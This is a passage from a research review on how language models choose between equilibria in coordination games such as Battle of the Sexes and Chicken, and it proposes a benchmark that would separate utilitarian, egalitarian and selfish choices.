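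Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o went from almost always failing to coordinate with its partner to coordinating moderately well. With messages, it improved only slightly. Llama 4 Maverick improved a little without messages and became slightly worse with them, although messages seemed to help it in Vietnamese. The results varied widely and each condition had only ten runs, so it is hard to conclude more than that messages did not reliably help.

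Farrell and Rabin's "odd" or "even" trick needs only one word from each player. Llama 4 Maverick's messages in the repeated games averaged more than 500 characters, so message length did not prevent it from using the trick.

Buscemi and colleagues note that always meeting at one player's favourite could be a sign of dominance. However, they measured success by the players' combined reward, which is 17 at either equilibrium and so cannot show which player gave way.

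### Unequal games that still miss the trade-off

Akata and colleagues also tested games that give the players unequal roles. They scored each model by its own payoff as a share of the most it could have earned, so the scores do not show which equilibrium a pair reached. A deeper limitation is that each player's payoffs in the example matrices for these games are only ranks from 1 to 4, with 4 the best.

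With payoffs of this kind, the utilitarian and the egalitarian can never strictly prefer different equilibria. A player getting their worst outcome would gain by switching, so every equilibrium payoff is 2, 3 or 4. If one equilibrium pays (4,4), both players prefer it, and it has both the higher minimum and the larger total. Otherwise, if one equilibrium has a higher minimum than the other, its minimum is 3 and the other's is 2, so its total is at least 6 and the other's is at most 6. The totals can tie, as with (4,2) and (3,3), but the equilibrium with the lower minimum can never have the larger total.

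A benchmark that includes every possible ranking of outcomes may therefore still leave out the conflict between total welfare and equality. To create that conflict, researchers have to choose the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

### Newer models and other settings

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model saw the payoffs and played a single round against a partner it knew was a copy of itself. A score of 1 means the pair achieved the largest total, 0 means they did only as well as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 is the lowest possible score.

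Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna was weaker in Battle of the Sexes, with a score between 0.47 and 0.60. If the equilibria pay (3,2) and (2,3), this range corresponds to meeting in 72% to 79% of encounters, compared with 48% in the randomised equilibrium. Gemma 4 e4B, a small model, scored −0.88, which corresponds to meeting about 6% of the time. In Chicken, most of the smaller models scored near 0, while the two larger models did much better.

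Sinishaw and colleagues varied the order of the options so that a habit of choosing the first one would not look like coordination. This works in some games, but not in Battle of the Sexes if both copies of a model see the same order, because two copies that always choose the first option will make the same choice every time, whichever option is first.

The prompt also told each model to maximise its own reward, so the experiment could not show what a model would do for the sake of fairness or total welfare. The scoring would also penalise an egalitarian model. In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, the totals are 5 at B, 4 at S and 2 in the randomised equilibrium. Scored by its gain over that equilibrium, a pair that always met at S would get only two-thirds of the maximum, despite coordinating perfectly.

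Models do worse when they have to play on a visual grid. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used ten games, including a version of Battle of the Sexes called Battle of the Colors, to test fifteen models that can process images. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible play scores 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 33.8, and most models scored below 5.

Poor vision does not explain all of this, because the models identified between 72% and 91% of the visual elements correctly. OpenAI's o3 predicted other players' next moves slightly more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro (61.5% against 60%), but its score in the game was only half as high. As with GPT-4, predicting a partner's moves was not enough to coordinate with them. This game is also symmetric.

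*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's open models on a bargaining task where both players lose if they claim the same item. The models usually avoided claiming the same item and did well for both sides. The larger model did better than the smaller one, but longer reasoning did not help.

A model's general tendency to cooperate may be a poor predictor of which equilibrium it would choose. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Their coordination rates were fairly similar, from 62% to 85%, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. More cooperative models did not demand less when bargaining with other models, so a model that cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma may still insist on the equilibrium that favours it in Battle of the Sexes.

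Cooperation also changed between generations of models, falling from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's smaller models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. If preferences between equilibria change as much, researchers would have to retest them in each new model.

### A test that would separate the standards

None of these tests gives models a choice between two equilibria where one has the larger total and the other is better for the worse-off player. There may be no published test that does. The asymmetric Battle of the Sexes would make a simple one, provided that each model plays both roles:

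| What the model does | As row player | As column player |
|---|---|---|
| Insists on its own favourite | B | S |
| Gives way | S | B |
| Chooses the larger total | B | B |
| Protects the worse-off player | S | S |

A choice in one role is ambiguous by itself, because a row player that goes to B may be selfish or utilitarian, and a column player that goes to S may be selfish or egalitarian. The choices in both roles together distinguish all four patterns. The prompt should say that the payoffs are sums of money that matter equally to both players, and it should not tell the model to maximise its own reward.

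Varying the row player's payoff at B would give a more precise answer:

| Payoffs at B (S always pays 2, 2) | Utilitarian | Nash product | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 1 | S | S | S |
| 3.5, 1 | B | S | S |
| 5, 1 | B | B | S |

A model that always chooses S might be following the egalitarian principle, which maximizes the worse-off player's payoff, or the equity principle, which favors more equal payoffs. A game with equilibria of (9,3) and (2,4) would distinguish them, because the egalitarian principle selects (9,3) and the equity principle selects (2,4).

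A column player might still choose B because it expects the row player to insist, rather than because it prefers the larger total. The researchers should therefore also ask each model to choose an outcome for both players as a neutral arbitrator. When Aoyagi and colleagues let column players choose the outcome alone, most chose the equal one, although most of them conceded in the game itself. A similar difference in a language model would show that its strategy doesn't match its view of a good outcome.

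Chicken would be harder to interpret. With payoffs of (8,1) and (2,5) at the equilibria, a utilitarian goes straight as the row player and swerves as the column player. An egalitarian who wants an equilibrium does the reverse. But a model that swerves in both roles could be aiming for the equal payoffs of (4,4), as an egalitarian might, or just avoiding the risk of a crash. Since both sides swerved in 77% of the Chicken scenarios in *GT-HarmBench*, many models would probably swerve in both roles here too.

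The order and labels of the options should vary independently for the two players, so that they cannot coordinate just by always choosing the first option. The test should present the game through many different stories and also as a payoff matrix alone. *GT-HarmBench* ran the same scenarios five times, and 92% of the results matched the most common result for their scenario. Repeating a single prompt hundreds of times would therefore measure precisely how a model responds to that prompt, but would give little evidence of a general preference.
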